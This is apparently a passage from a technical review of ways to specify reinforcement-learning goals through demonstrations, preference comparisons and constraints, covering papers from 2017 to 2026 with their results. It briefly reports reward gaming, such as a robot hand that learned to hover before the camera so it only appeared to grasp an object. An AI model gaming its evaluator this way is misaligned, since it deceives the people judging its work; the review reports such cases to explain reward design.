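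More data doesn't always help. In one *OmniTrack* (2026) comparison, the success rate fell from 95.1% to 88.2% when the training set grew eightfold. The researchers stress that the reference motions must be physically possible for the robot. All their models trained for the same number of iterations, so less practice per motion may also have contributed. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a general tracker trained on only about 3.5 hours of motion, after its developers had removed infeasible, low-quality and repetitive clips.

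Other design choices are harder to judge because each research group changes several at once. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) varied them within a single open-source system, including how much of its recent history the policy sees. Some choices clearly affected tracking, while others mainly changed how hard the motors worked or how complex training was. The policies also ran on a real G1 without further training.

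A recorded motion also depends on the surroundings it was recorded in. Luo and colleagues had to remove clips of people climbing stairs or sitting, which the robot couldn't execute. And if someone moves a table, the robot still earns full reward for reaching towards its old position. They address this by having another program produce a new reference motion to suit the situation. In one set-up, a model that takes in images and instructions directed the tracker through five tasks, with an average success rate of 75%. The robot put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 trials, and threw a can into a pedal bin in 6 of 10. The model has to work out which movements will achieve the goal, and the tracker carries them out.

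### Inferring the goal behind the actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The agent can then pursue that reward in its own way. A common approach describes each trajectory $\tau$ by a few features, $\phi_i(\tau)$, such as its total distance from a laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the algorithm looks for the weights $\theta_i$ that make the demonstrations most likely.

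Usually, more than one reward fits a demonstration. For example, ABABABABAB fits the 20 numbers of the counting panel, the one-line reward and even a reward of zero everywhere. Algorithms therefore need further assumptions to choose among them.

One usual assumption is that people choose better trajectories more often, but not always. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write this as

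$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\!\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\beta_i$ stands for how much attention the demonstrator pays to feature $i$. Suppose two paths differ only by one unit of distance from the laptop. If the weight and the attention are both 1, the person takes the more distant path 73% of the time. If either is zero, the split is 50–50. The demonstrations can't reveal whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but wasn't paying attention.

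As on the grid with the moved gap, this ambiguity matters most when the surroundings change. If the laptop always stood in a far corner, a reward that ignores it and a reward that strongly protects it may produce the same paths. Once someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the robot with the protective reward goes around it, and the other carries coffee over the keyboard.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

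If the inferred reward captures the purpose of the demonstrations, the agent can perform better than the demonstrator. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people steered a robot arm with a controller that moved it along only one axis at a time. The arm can move along all axes at once, so copying the demonstrations would make it slower than it needs to be.

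Li and colleagues use the demonstrations only to measure progress. A neural network learns a value $f(s)$ for each state. It is trained to output $\delta^{d}$ for a state $d$ steps before the end of a demonstration, where $\delta$ is just below 1. The reward for a step is the rise in this value, $f(s') - f(s)$, whichever action caused it. As with shaping bonuses, the rises add up to the same total for every route to the goal, so only discounting favours routes that make progress sooner.

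An earlier version of this idea gave low values to every state outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. The new method looks for stretches of the robot's own runs that start and end in states where the network is confident, and fills in the values between those states. Suppose a four-step shortcut connects a state 20 steps from the goal to one 8 steps from it. The three states in between are assigned distances of 17, 14 and 11 steps, so each step of the shortcut gets as much reward as three demonstrated steps.

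The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real arm:

- On a grid, the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns and took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally. It averaged 25.2 steps, close to the best possible 24, and none of the other methods beat the demonstrator.
- In a maze, demonstrators with limited acceleration took 264 steps on average. The new method took about 100, and the earlier progress-based method took 113.
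- A real arm picked up a cube in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a cloned policy. (Li and colleagues call this ten times faster, but the ratio is about eight.)

The method was sensitive to some settings. When the network trained on the demonstration for ten rounds beforehand instead of two, the robot took 33.5 steps on the grid, slightly more than the demonstrator. The real task was also simple, with one cube in one of three starting positions.

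Because the reward ignores actions, it still makes sense when the robot has more actions available than the person did. It requires a clear goal state and treats everything before that state as a means of reaching it. This suits picking up a cube but not dancing, because the agent could skip the movements and go straight to the final pose. The designer has to tell the agent which kind of task it is, because the agent can't work that out from the recorded states.

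### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Merker and colleagues have a robot look for gaps in its instructions and ask about them. The robot carries a cup across a table, and should keep the cup upright and low while staying away from a laptop and a person. A demonstrator who concentrates on the cup may pass the laptop at varying distances.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because features that the person controlled carefully should vary little. To decide how much variation is suspicious, it compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore the feature. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the feature it asked about and on the old ones for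 the rest.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and received up to five more. Asking about features that varied suspiciously generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones. In tests with four irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first removed the features that a typical person wouldn't care about.

The researchers also tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Everyone tried three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without further comment, showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The table shows how much the learned reward improved, as a fraction of the range from the worst trajectory to the best:

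| Request | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only request that helped on average, but the gain was about 2% of the range. Neither the differences in workload nor the preferences were significant. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result doesn't show the effect of errors in detecting it.

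Most of the gain came from how the algorithm interpreted the new demonstrations. When it weighted the old and new ones equally, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than the other requests. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. Naming the feature still changed what people did. Those who heard the name mostly reported concentrating on that feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

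Too little variation can also make an irrelevant feature look important. If the laptop never moves and every path happens to pass it at a similar distance, that distance may look carefully controlled. Ten identical recordings of ABABABABAB would likewise suggest that every press matters. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting more demonstrations. On the button panel, that would take ten yes-or-no questions, one for each press.

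## Preferences: comparing one attempt with another

A person can't easily demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, but can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, a person compares pairs of attempts, an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Developers of language models use the same idea when they train on people's choices between answers.

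### From choices to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. A person watches two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each one or two seconds long. A neural network $\hat r$ gives every step a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the two totals into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

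$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The predicted chance that one attempt is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If the totals are equal, each attempt has a 50% chance. The attempt with the higher total has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

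The network learns by minimizing a loss over all the comparisons collected so far:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, and both are ½ for a tie. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the network gave the chosen clip a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it gave 27%.

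Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize the predicted rewards.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's runs and shows them to the person.
3. The network trains on the growing set of comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues averaged several networks and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

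The comparisons have to continue during training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the network sometimes learned only part of the goal from the early clips. An agent playing the video game Pong, for example, learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. On the panel that counts presses, adding 5 to the reward for both buttons at the third press doesn't change how any two full runs compare. This particular ambiguity is harmless because the best run stays the same.

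### The backflip

In the 2017 paper's best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright after each one. This took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

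$$\text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

The first term measures how fast the robot rolls backwards, and the term "vel_act" multiplies the motor commands by the speeds of the joints. A robot trained on this reward does flip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant". The researchers were judging two videos themselves, and they had trained one of the robots to match their taste. The formula is also far shorter than a neural network trained on 900 answers. The comparisons saved the designer time and made it unnecessary to work out a formula.

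Comparisons are limited by how well the judge can see each attempt. In one experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

In a more recent test, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*) had one person compare 1.25-second clips of a simulated drone attempting continuous vertical loops. Collecting 1,000 usable answers and training the drone took 4 hours and 43 minutes. A real 220-gram drone then flew the loops without further training. With new comparisons and the same settings, it also learned a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

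The judge had previously written a reward for the loops by hand, and it matched the judge's own choices only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward, since people judge smoothness and timing, which are hard to score step by step. But they also say that choices between similar attempts are noisy. With only one judge, the figure doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from faults in the reward and how much from inconsistent judging.

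### How many comparisons a sequence takes

Suppose a judge has one of the 1,024 button sequences in mind. Identifying it takes at least ten yes-or-no answers, and ten comparisons are enough if the judge always prefers the sequence with more correct presses. The algorithm compares AAAAAAAAAA with BAAAAAAAAA, keeps the winner, changes the second press, and so on. Each answer settles one press. (A judge who can state the sequence would be quicker to type it. Comparisons are for judges who can only recognize what they want.)

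This depends on the judge giving partial credit. If the judge only considers whether the whole sequence is correct, any two wrong sequences tie. Each comparison then rules out only two candidates, so the algorithm needs about 256 comparisons on average.

Noise raises the number too. Information theory gives the most that an unreliable answer can convey, and so roughly the fewest answers that can identify the sequence reliably:

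| How often the judge is wrong | Information per answer | Answers needed for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 27% | 0.16 bits | 63 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

The 5% row matches Christiano and colleagues' assumption, because half of random answers are right by luck. Simple methods need more answers than the numbers in the table. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, ten single comparisons have only a 35% chance of all being correct. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 92% but takes 50 comparisons.

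The judge makes more errors when two attempts are nearly identical, so the pairs that isolate a single press are the hardest to judge. If each correct press adds 1 to the total in the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge picks the better of two sequences that differ in one press only 73% of the time (the 27% row). Comparing AAAAAAAAAA with BBBBBBBBBB is easier, and the first such answer gives about half a bit of information. But it shows only which button is probably more common in the correct sequence, so the algorithm has to combine many such answers to work out each press.

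Learning a longer sequence takes more answers, even from a perfect judge, because 1,000 presses contain 1,000 bits. A real judge may also overlook one wrong press among 1,000. When two long runs differ in many places, the algorithm has to determine which differences mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that this difficulty caused the noise in its results, which are based on comparisons of full runs.

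Shorter clips reduce that problem. Christiano and colleagues found that the network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The shortest option is to compare single actions. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a smaller label requirement for comparing actions than for comparing whole trajectories, though the number of labels per step still grows with the square of the run's length. But the judge then has to know which action will turn out better, which may be harder than recognizing a good result.

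### What a sum of step scores can't learn

People can judge a clip as a whole, but Christiano and colleagues' network scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The reward it learns therefore has the same limits as any other Markov reward, however good people's judgments are.

Take the two-press panel and a judge who always prefers AB and BA to AA and BB. Let $x$ be the network's reward for pressing B second minus its reward for pressing A second, and let $y$ be its reward for pressing A first minus its reward for pressing B first. AB then beats AA by $x$ and BB by $y$, while BA beats AA by $-y$ and BB by $-x$. If the data contain each of these four comparisons equally often, the loss is proportional to

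$$\log(1+e^{-x}) + \log(1+e^{x}) + \log(1+e^{-y}) + \log(1+e^{y})$$

This is smallest when $x$ and $y$ are both 0. The best-fitting reward therefore rates all four sequences the same and gives each of the judge's choices a probability of 50%, even though the judge is never unsure. More comparisons would lead to the same reward.

A two-second clip of the coffee robot arriving at the office can't show whether it picked up coffee a minute earlier, so the judge may not know which clip to prefer. The 2017 formula also ignores when things happen within a clip, because it adds up the rewards without discounting.

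Hopper learned a backflip despite this. The drone's learned reward also scores single steps, which works as long as the current position, orientation and speed show which part of the movement comes next.

### Reward models that read the whole attempt

Christiano and colleagues mention the obvious remedy, a reward network that reads the whole sequence of observations. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built one with the kind of neural network that language models use. It replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with

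$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on every step of the clip up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the entire clip. The weights allow for judges who remember a few striking moments. In a maze, they rose sharply when a simulated four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

The researchers made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each of 12 tasks and trained agents on existing recordings. The table gives average scores, where 100 means expert performance in the first two rows and success in every attempt in the third:

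| Tasks (four of each) | Markov reward model | History-based model, equal weights | Preference Transformer | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm moving objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Kim and colleagues also taught Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. An agent with a Markov reward model failed to learn it, apparently because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned in the air, which the current state doesn't record.

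They also found that simulated judges, which only add up a task's rewards, often disagree with people. On some easy tasks, the older reward models did well with simulated judges but worse with people, so results from simulated judges may be too optimistic.

Reading the whole attempt makes it harder to assign credit to single steps. The weights $w_t$ depend on steps that come after the agent acts, so Kim and colleagues train the agent on $\hat r_t$ alone. As a result, the agent doesn't maximize quite the same score that the network fitted to people's choices. In the benchmark tests, the agent's policy also saw only the current state, so two steps that looked identical to it could earn different rewards.

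A model can also give each finished run a single score. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, trained such a model to compare with their own method. They note that it can rank runs but can't provide rewards for individual steps. An agent could still receive the score at the end of each run, but it would have to learn which steps had earned it.

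A reward machine keeps both the memory and the step rewards. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that infers a reward machine from comparisons. REMAP asks a teacher to rank sequences of events. It gives two histories the same machine state if adding the same continuation to both has always produced sequences that rank equally. It then proposes a machine, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a sequence that the machine scores wrongly, along with the right score.

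For "press B exactly once", which needs three states and two scores, REMAP makes at most four proposals. If no counterexample is longer than ten presses, it needs rankings for at most 387 different sequences. In tests on 14 tasks, such as delivering coffee and making tools in a set order, it always found the right machine. But the teacher in these tests was a program. A person would have to rank hundreds of sequences without contradicting themselves and spot the errors in a proposed machine. A variant checks each proposal against random sequences instead of relying on the teacher to spot errors, and checking more sequences makes it more likely to be right.

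*RLAF* (2025) uses a finite-state machine to produce the preferences, then trains a network to learn a reward from them. This needs no human judge, but the machine must already exist.

### Attempts that never happened

All the methods that learn from an agent's clips need attempts to compare, including bad ones. That is expensive on a real robot and dangerous when the task is to give a patient insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore developed EARS, which makes up the attempts:

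1. Two instances of a language model, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator, discuss what could matter. They write a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition, and guess a range for each feature's total over a run.
2. The software draws a random total for each feature. The result is an *imagined trajectory*, which may be physically impossible.
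3. A judge compares imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features. The software picks pairs on which the rewards still in contention disagree.
4. The algorithm fits a weight to each feature. The weighted sum is the reward.

The researchers tested EARS on setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two target reward functions. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which here is 1 if the learned reward ranks 500 simulated runs exactly as the target does.

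The alternative was to have the language model, Gemini 3, write the reward function directly. For the insulin target that puts the patient's health first, the results were:

| Description of the goal | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | – |
| What a careful person might write | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Very detailed, based on the target's code | 0.21 | 0.84 |

A description based on the target's own code therefore helped barely more than no description. In the EARS column, a language model read the same description and then made the comparisons. So it did much better at choosing between two outcomes than at writing a formula for all of them, much as people do. Making the comparisons this way required many more calls to the language model.

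EARS didn't always do better than writing the reward directly. For the traffic target that rewards only average speed, the detailed description gave 1.00 with direct writing and 0.97 with EARS. For the other traffic target, which also rewards safe distances, the figures were 0.17 and 0.20, so neither method worked. With the less detailed description, EARS did worse than direct writing on that target. Each figure is an average of three attempts, and results for directly written insulin rewards varied widely between attempts.

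No people made comparisons in these tests, so it is still unknown whether a doctor could sensibly choose between two lists of totals that no patient could produce. The researchers also measured only how rewards rank runs, not how agents trained on those rewards behave.

EARS has a more basic limitation for exact sequences, because an imagined trajectory lists only totals, not the order of actions. ABABABABAB and BABABABABA both have five A's and five B's, so EARS can't distinguish them unless one of its features already depends on order, such as the number of correct presses.

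### Correcting a reward instead of starting from nothing

A designer who can write a rough reward can use comparisons to correct it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, split the reward into a fixed part $r^0$ and a learned part $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

The fixed part might be minus the distance from the robot's hand to a button. It gives the agent some direction before anyone has compared any clips, so the first clips are easier to judge. The comparisons train only the learned part, which stays between −1 and 1.

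Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of fixed part on eight simulated tasks, including pressing a button, opening a door and walking. One was a simple hand-written formula, another was code by the language model GPT-5, and the last was a reward inferred from demonstrations. All three generally learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard preference method that starts without a reward. On the button task, the combination also coped better with wrong answers. The table gives success rates after 500,000 steps, compared with another preference method, MRN:

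| Fixed part | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (MRN) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

In separate tests on two tasks, agents trained only on the fixed, hand-written formula $r^0$ succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained on the combination of $r^0$ and the learned part succeeded 100% of the time. They still reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of $r^0$, because the learned part can use $r^0$ as an input and learn that lower values are better.

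The method also worked on a real robot arm after training in simulation. When picking up a block and moving it to a target, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts after 800,000 training steps, compared with 0% for PEBBLE. The gap was much smaller for pushing a block, with 95% success compared with 90% for PEBBLE.

Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward. In the one test with people, five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster than with PEBBLE. But the volunteers saw each clip's total reward above the video, which may have influenced their choices. Both parts of the reward score single steps, so the method makes a Markov reward easier to learn but doesn't expand what that reward can express.

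### Saying which features matter

A comparison shows which attempt is better but not why. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gets the reason from a spoken or written correction. If someone tells a coffee-carrying robot not to spill on the laptop, a language model can edit the robot's list of features: it can *add* the distance to the laptop, *generalize* it to all electronics, and *mask* irrelevant features such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weight of each remaining feature from demonstrations.

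The researchers tested the system, called FLEX, in seven scenarios on a nine-by-nine grid, each requiring a different combination of edits. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. When a scenario required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99. A system that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them from a long list scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.78.

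In another experiment, a simulated robot arm carried coffee past electronics, a candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it through a series of five, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching simulated paths, and rated FLEX significantly higher than both single-edit systems for understanding what they meant. Their corrections, combined with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, also led to the right reward by the end of the series.

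FLEX relies on common sense, so it handles widely shared preferences better than personal ones. It also uses a correction only to learn which features matter, so it ignores "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". Because its reward adds up features of single states, it can't express an order of events that the state doesn't record.

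## Constraints: ruling sequences out

Some wishes are easier to state as limits than as rewards. For example, a designer might want a video game character to reach its goal quickly, but also to stay out of the lava and keep a landmark in view. In a *constrained decision process*, the agent maximizes one reward while the expected totals of other quantities, called costs, stay within limits:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every cost } k$$

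Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit on that total. A minimum, such as "at least one A", can be written as a limit by reversing the signs. No amount of reward makes up for breaking a limit, whereas an agent may accept a penalty if the reward is high enough.

### Why a penalty chosen by hand often misses

The simplest way to discourage a cost is to subtract a fixed penalty for it from the reward. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated arena. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, standing in lava at most 1% of the time and running out of energy at most 1% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights per requirement and trained one agent for each combination:

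| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Agents ignored the requirements when the weights were low and neglected the goal when the weights were high. A finer search or longer training might have found a good combination of weights, but each extra requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

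A penalty weight sets how much reward offsets each unit of cost, but it does not set the level of the cost. In an example from Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), *Position*, a neural network may keep at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one. A weight that works for one task may also be wrong for another. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested weight that preserved at least three quarters of the return ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks.

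Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a limit from 1% to 3% is a visible change, but lowering a penalty's weight can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for preferences that are negotiable.

Sometimes no weight guarantees the best behavior that a limit allows. Suppose an agent presses A or B once per run, loses a point if it presses A, and must press A in at least half of its runs. It does best to press A exactly half the time. If a fixed bonus for pressing A replaces the requirement, the agent should always press B when the bonus is below 1 and always press A when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mix of A and B scores the same, including never pressing A. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses this problem in a simulation and calls the belief that the right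 weights turn limits into an ordinary reward the "scalarization fallacy".

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The *Lagrangian method* changes the weights, called multipliers, as the agent learns:

1. Start each multiplier $\lambda_k$ at zero or a small value.
2. Train the policy for a while on the combined reward $r - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is the cost of a step.
3. Measure the average total of each cost under the current policy.
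4. Raise the multiplier of any cost above its limit and lower the others, but never below zero:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,[\,J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\,]\right)$$

5. Return to step 2.

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multipliers change. If $\eta$ is 10 and the agent spends 5% of its time in lava instead of the permitted 1%, the multiplier rises by 0.4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price" for breaking the limit.

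The multiplier can oscillate instead of settling. In Szepesvári's simulation of the single press, the policy settled at pressing A with probability one half when the multiplier adapted faster than the policy. When the policy adapted faster, which is the more common design, it kept swinging between always and never pressing A. Newer methods are designed to reduce such swings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the multiplier respond smoothly to violations, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a system that a controller must keep stable.

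### Describing behaviour through limits

Researchers had used constrained learning almost exclusively for safety. Roy and colleagues proposed it as a general way to specify behaviour, and applied it to video game characters. Each constraint uses an indicator that is 1 when some event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its limit is the largest share of the time that the event may occur. A designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without working out how a penalty for lava should compare with the reward for reaching the goal.

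Their agents could meet each of five constraints separately: the three above, a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground. With all five at once, the agent obeyed the constraints but stopped reaching the goal. The researchers then added a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach the goal in at least 99% of runs, and the agent learned to satisfy all six. It learned faster when the multiplier for this sixth constraint could also increase the weight of the main reward, which gives feedback on progress towards the goal.

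They also had to stop the multipliers from growing without bound. In one test, they told the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and the multiplier kept rising until learning collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that these and the main reward's weight add up to 1. The full method also worked with four behavioural limits in a much larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

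These results don't fairly measure how much better limits are than hand-set penalties, because the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps and each agent in the penalty search trained for 3 million. Still, the designer could write down the limits in advance but had to search for the penalties. The study later became a chapter of the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites it alongside work on constraints for language models.

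### Two limits that admit AB and BA

No single reward can make AB and BA the only optimal sequences on the two-press panel, but two limits can allow them and rule out the other two. The designer counts the A's and requires the average count to be at least one and at most one. AB and BA each contain one A, while AA contains two and BB contains none. Similarly, two limits on the number of B's allow the ten sequences that press B exactly once and rule out the other 1,014.

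Miura proves that some set of such limits can separate good policies from bad ones if and only if no bad policy's list of action frequencies is a weighted average of the good policies' lists. Deterministic policies always meet this condition, unless a good policy and a bad one have identical lists. The number of limits needed is at most the number of bad policies, which can be large.

Policies that rely on chance can fail the test. Suppose an agent presses A with probability one half each time. It presses A once on average, so it meets both limits. Yet a quarter of its runs are AA and another quarter are BB, so half are wrong. Its list is exactly the average of the lists for AB and BA, so by Miura's theorem, no further limits on averages can rule out this agent and still allow AB and BA.

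Another agent that tosses a coin once and then performs either AB or BA in full has the same averages but never makes a mistake. For "press B exactly once", an agent that presses B with a 10% chance at each step also meets both limits, but only 39% of its runs contain exactly one B.

### Limits on every run

A limit on an average does little to restrict any single run. An agent allowed to spend an average of 1% of its time in lava could spend one run in a hundred entirely in lava. Such a rare failure may be acceptable for a game character but not for a surgical robot.

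A limit of zero is an exception, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in essentially every run. A designer can therefore forbid B by giving each B a cost of 1 and setting the limit to zero. The same method works for "AB or BA" if repeating the first press costs 1, but the state then has to record the first press. With that record, an ordinary reward can single out AB and BA without a limit.

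Multipliers can themselves supply some memory. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a hallway between them. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, but a deterministic policy always leaves the hallway for the same room and neglects the other.

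Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multipliers after training and include them in the state. When the agent neglects a room, that room's multiplier rises until the agent goes there, so the multipliers record how far the agent has fallen short in each room. They prove that, under standard assumptions, an endless run then meets its limits with probability one, and the average reward comes close to the best possible. But the guarantee covers only long-run shares of time, so it doesn't help with a sequence of two or ten presses.

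Limits that apply separately to every state are even stricter. In theory, they require a multiplier that varies with the state and action. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that a single multiplier was enough in practice, while *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network of multipliers.

### Do constraints refute the reward hypothesis?

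Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis appears too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With constraints, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as in the single-press example, but with $n$ constraints it never needs to do so in more than $n$ states.

Randomness can be hard to justify to customers or regulators, so a designer may insist on a deterministic policy, but even checking whether one can meet the limits is NP-hard. Szepesvári's proof uses a map of $N$ places joined by one-way roads, with a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its starting place. Two limits can force the return to equal what the agent would earn by coming back every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting every place once before returning, and finding such a round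 trip is a well-known hard problem.

The Lagrangian method still uses ordinary learning algorithms to improve the policy between changes to the multipliers. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) takes a similar approach to a broader class of problems, which includes constrained ones. It shows that no fixed Markov reward can express this class, but turns the problems into a game between the policy and a changing cost.

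How serious this is for the hypothesis depends on whether the designer cares about averages themselves. A government might, if it wants to keep average pollution below a threshold. But someone who wants AB or BA cares about each run, so the average is only a substitute for their real goal. Miura also notes that tasks like this one conflict with the independence axiom, so a defender of the hypothesis could reject them as incoherent.

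### Removing the forbidden actions

A designer who needs a guarantee for every run can remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. This is called *action masking*, and it works from the first training run. If the two-press panel records the first press, the mask can remove that button from the options for the second, leaving only the sequences AB and BA.

If the panel records only the number of presses, a mask can allow A, B or both at each press. The mask can therefore produce the same nine sets of sequences that a reward can make optimal, because Skalse and Abate's rule also amounts to a list of allowed actions in each state. A mask needs memory for the same tasks as a reward does.

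Masks also have to look ahead. For "press B exactly once", the mask must remove B after the first B and remove A at the tenth press if the agent hasn't pressed B yet. When actions have uncertain effects, the agent may reach a state where no remaining action is safe. Masks can also remove the best solution. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) gives an exact condition on the specification under which this doesn't happen.

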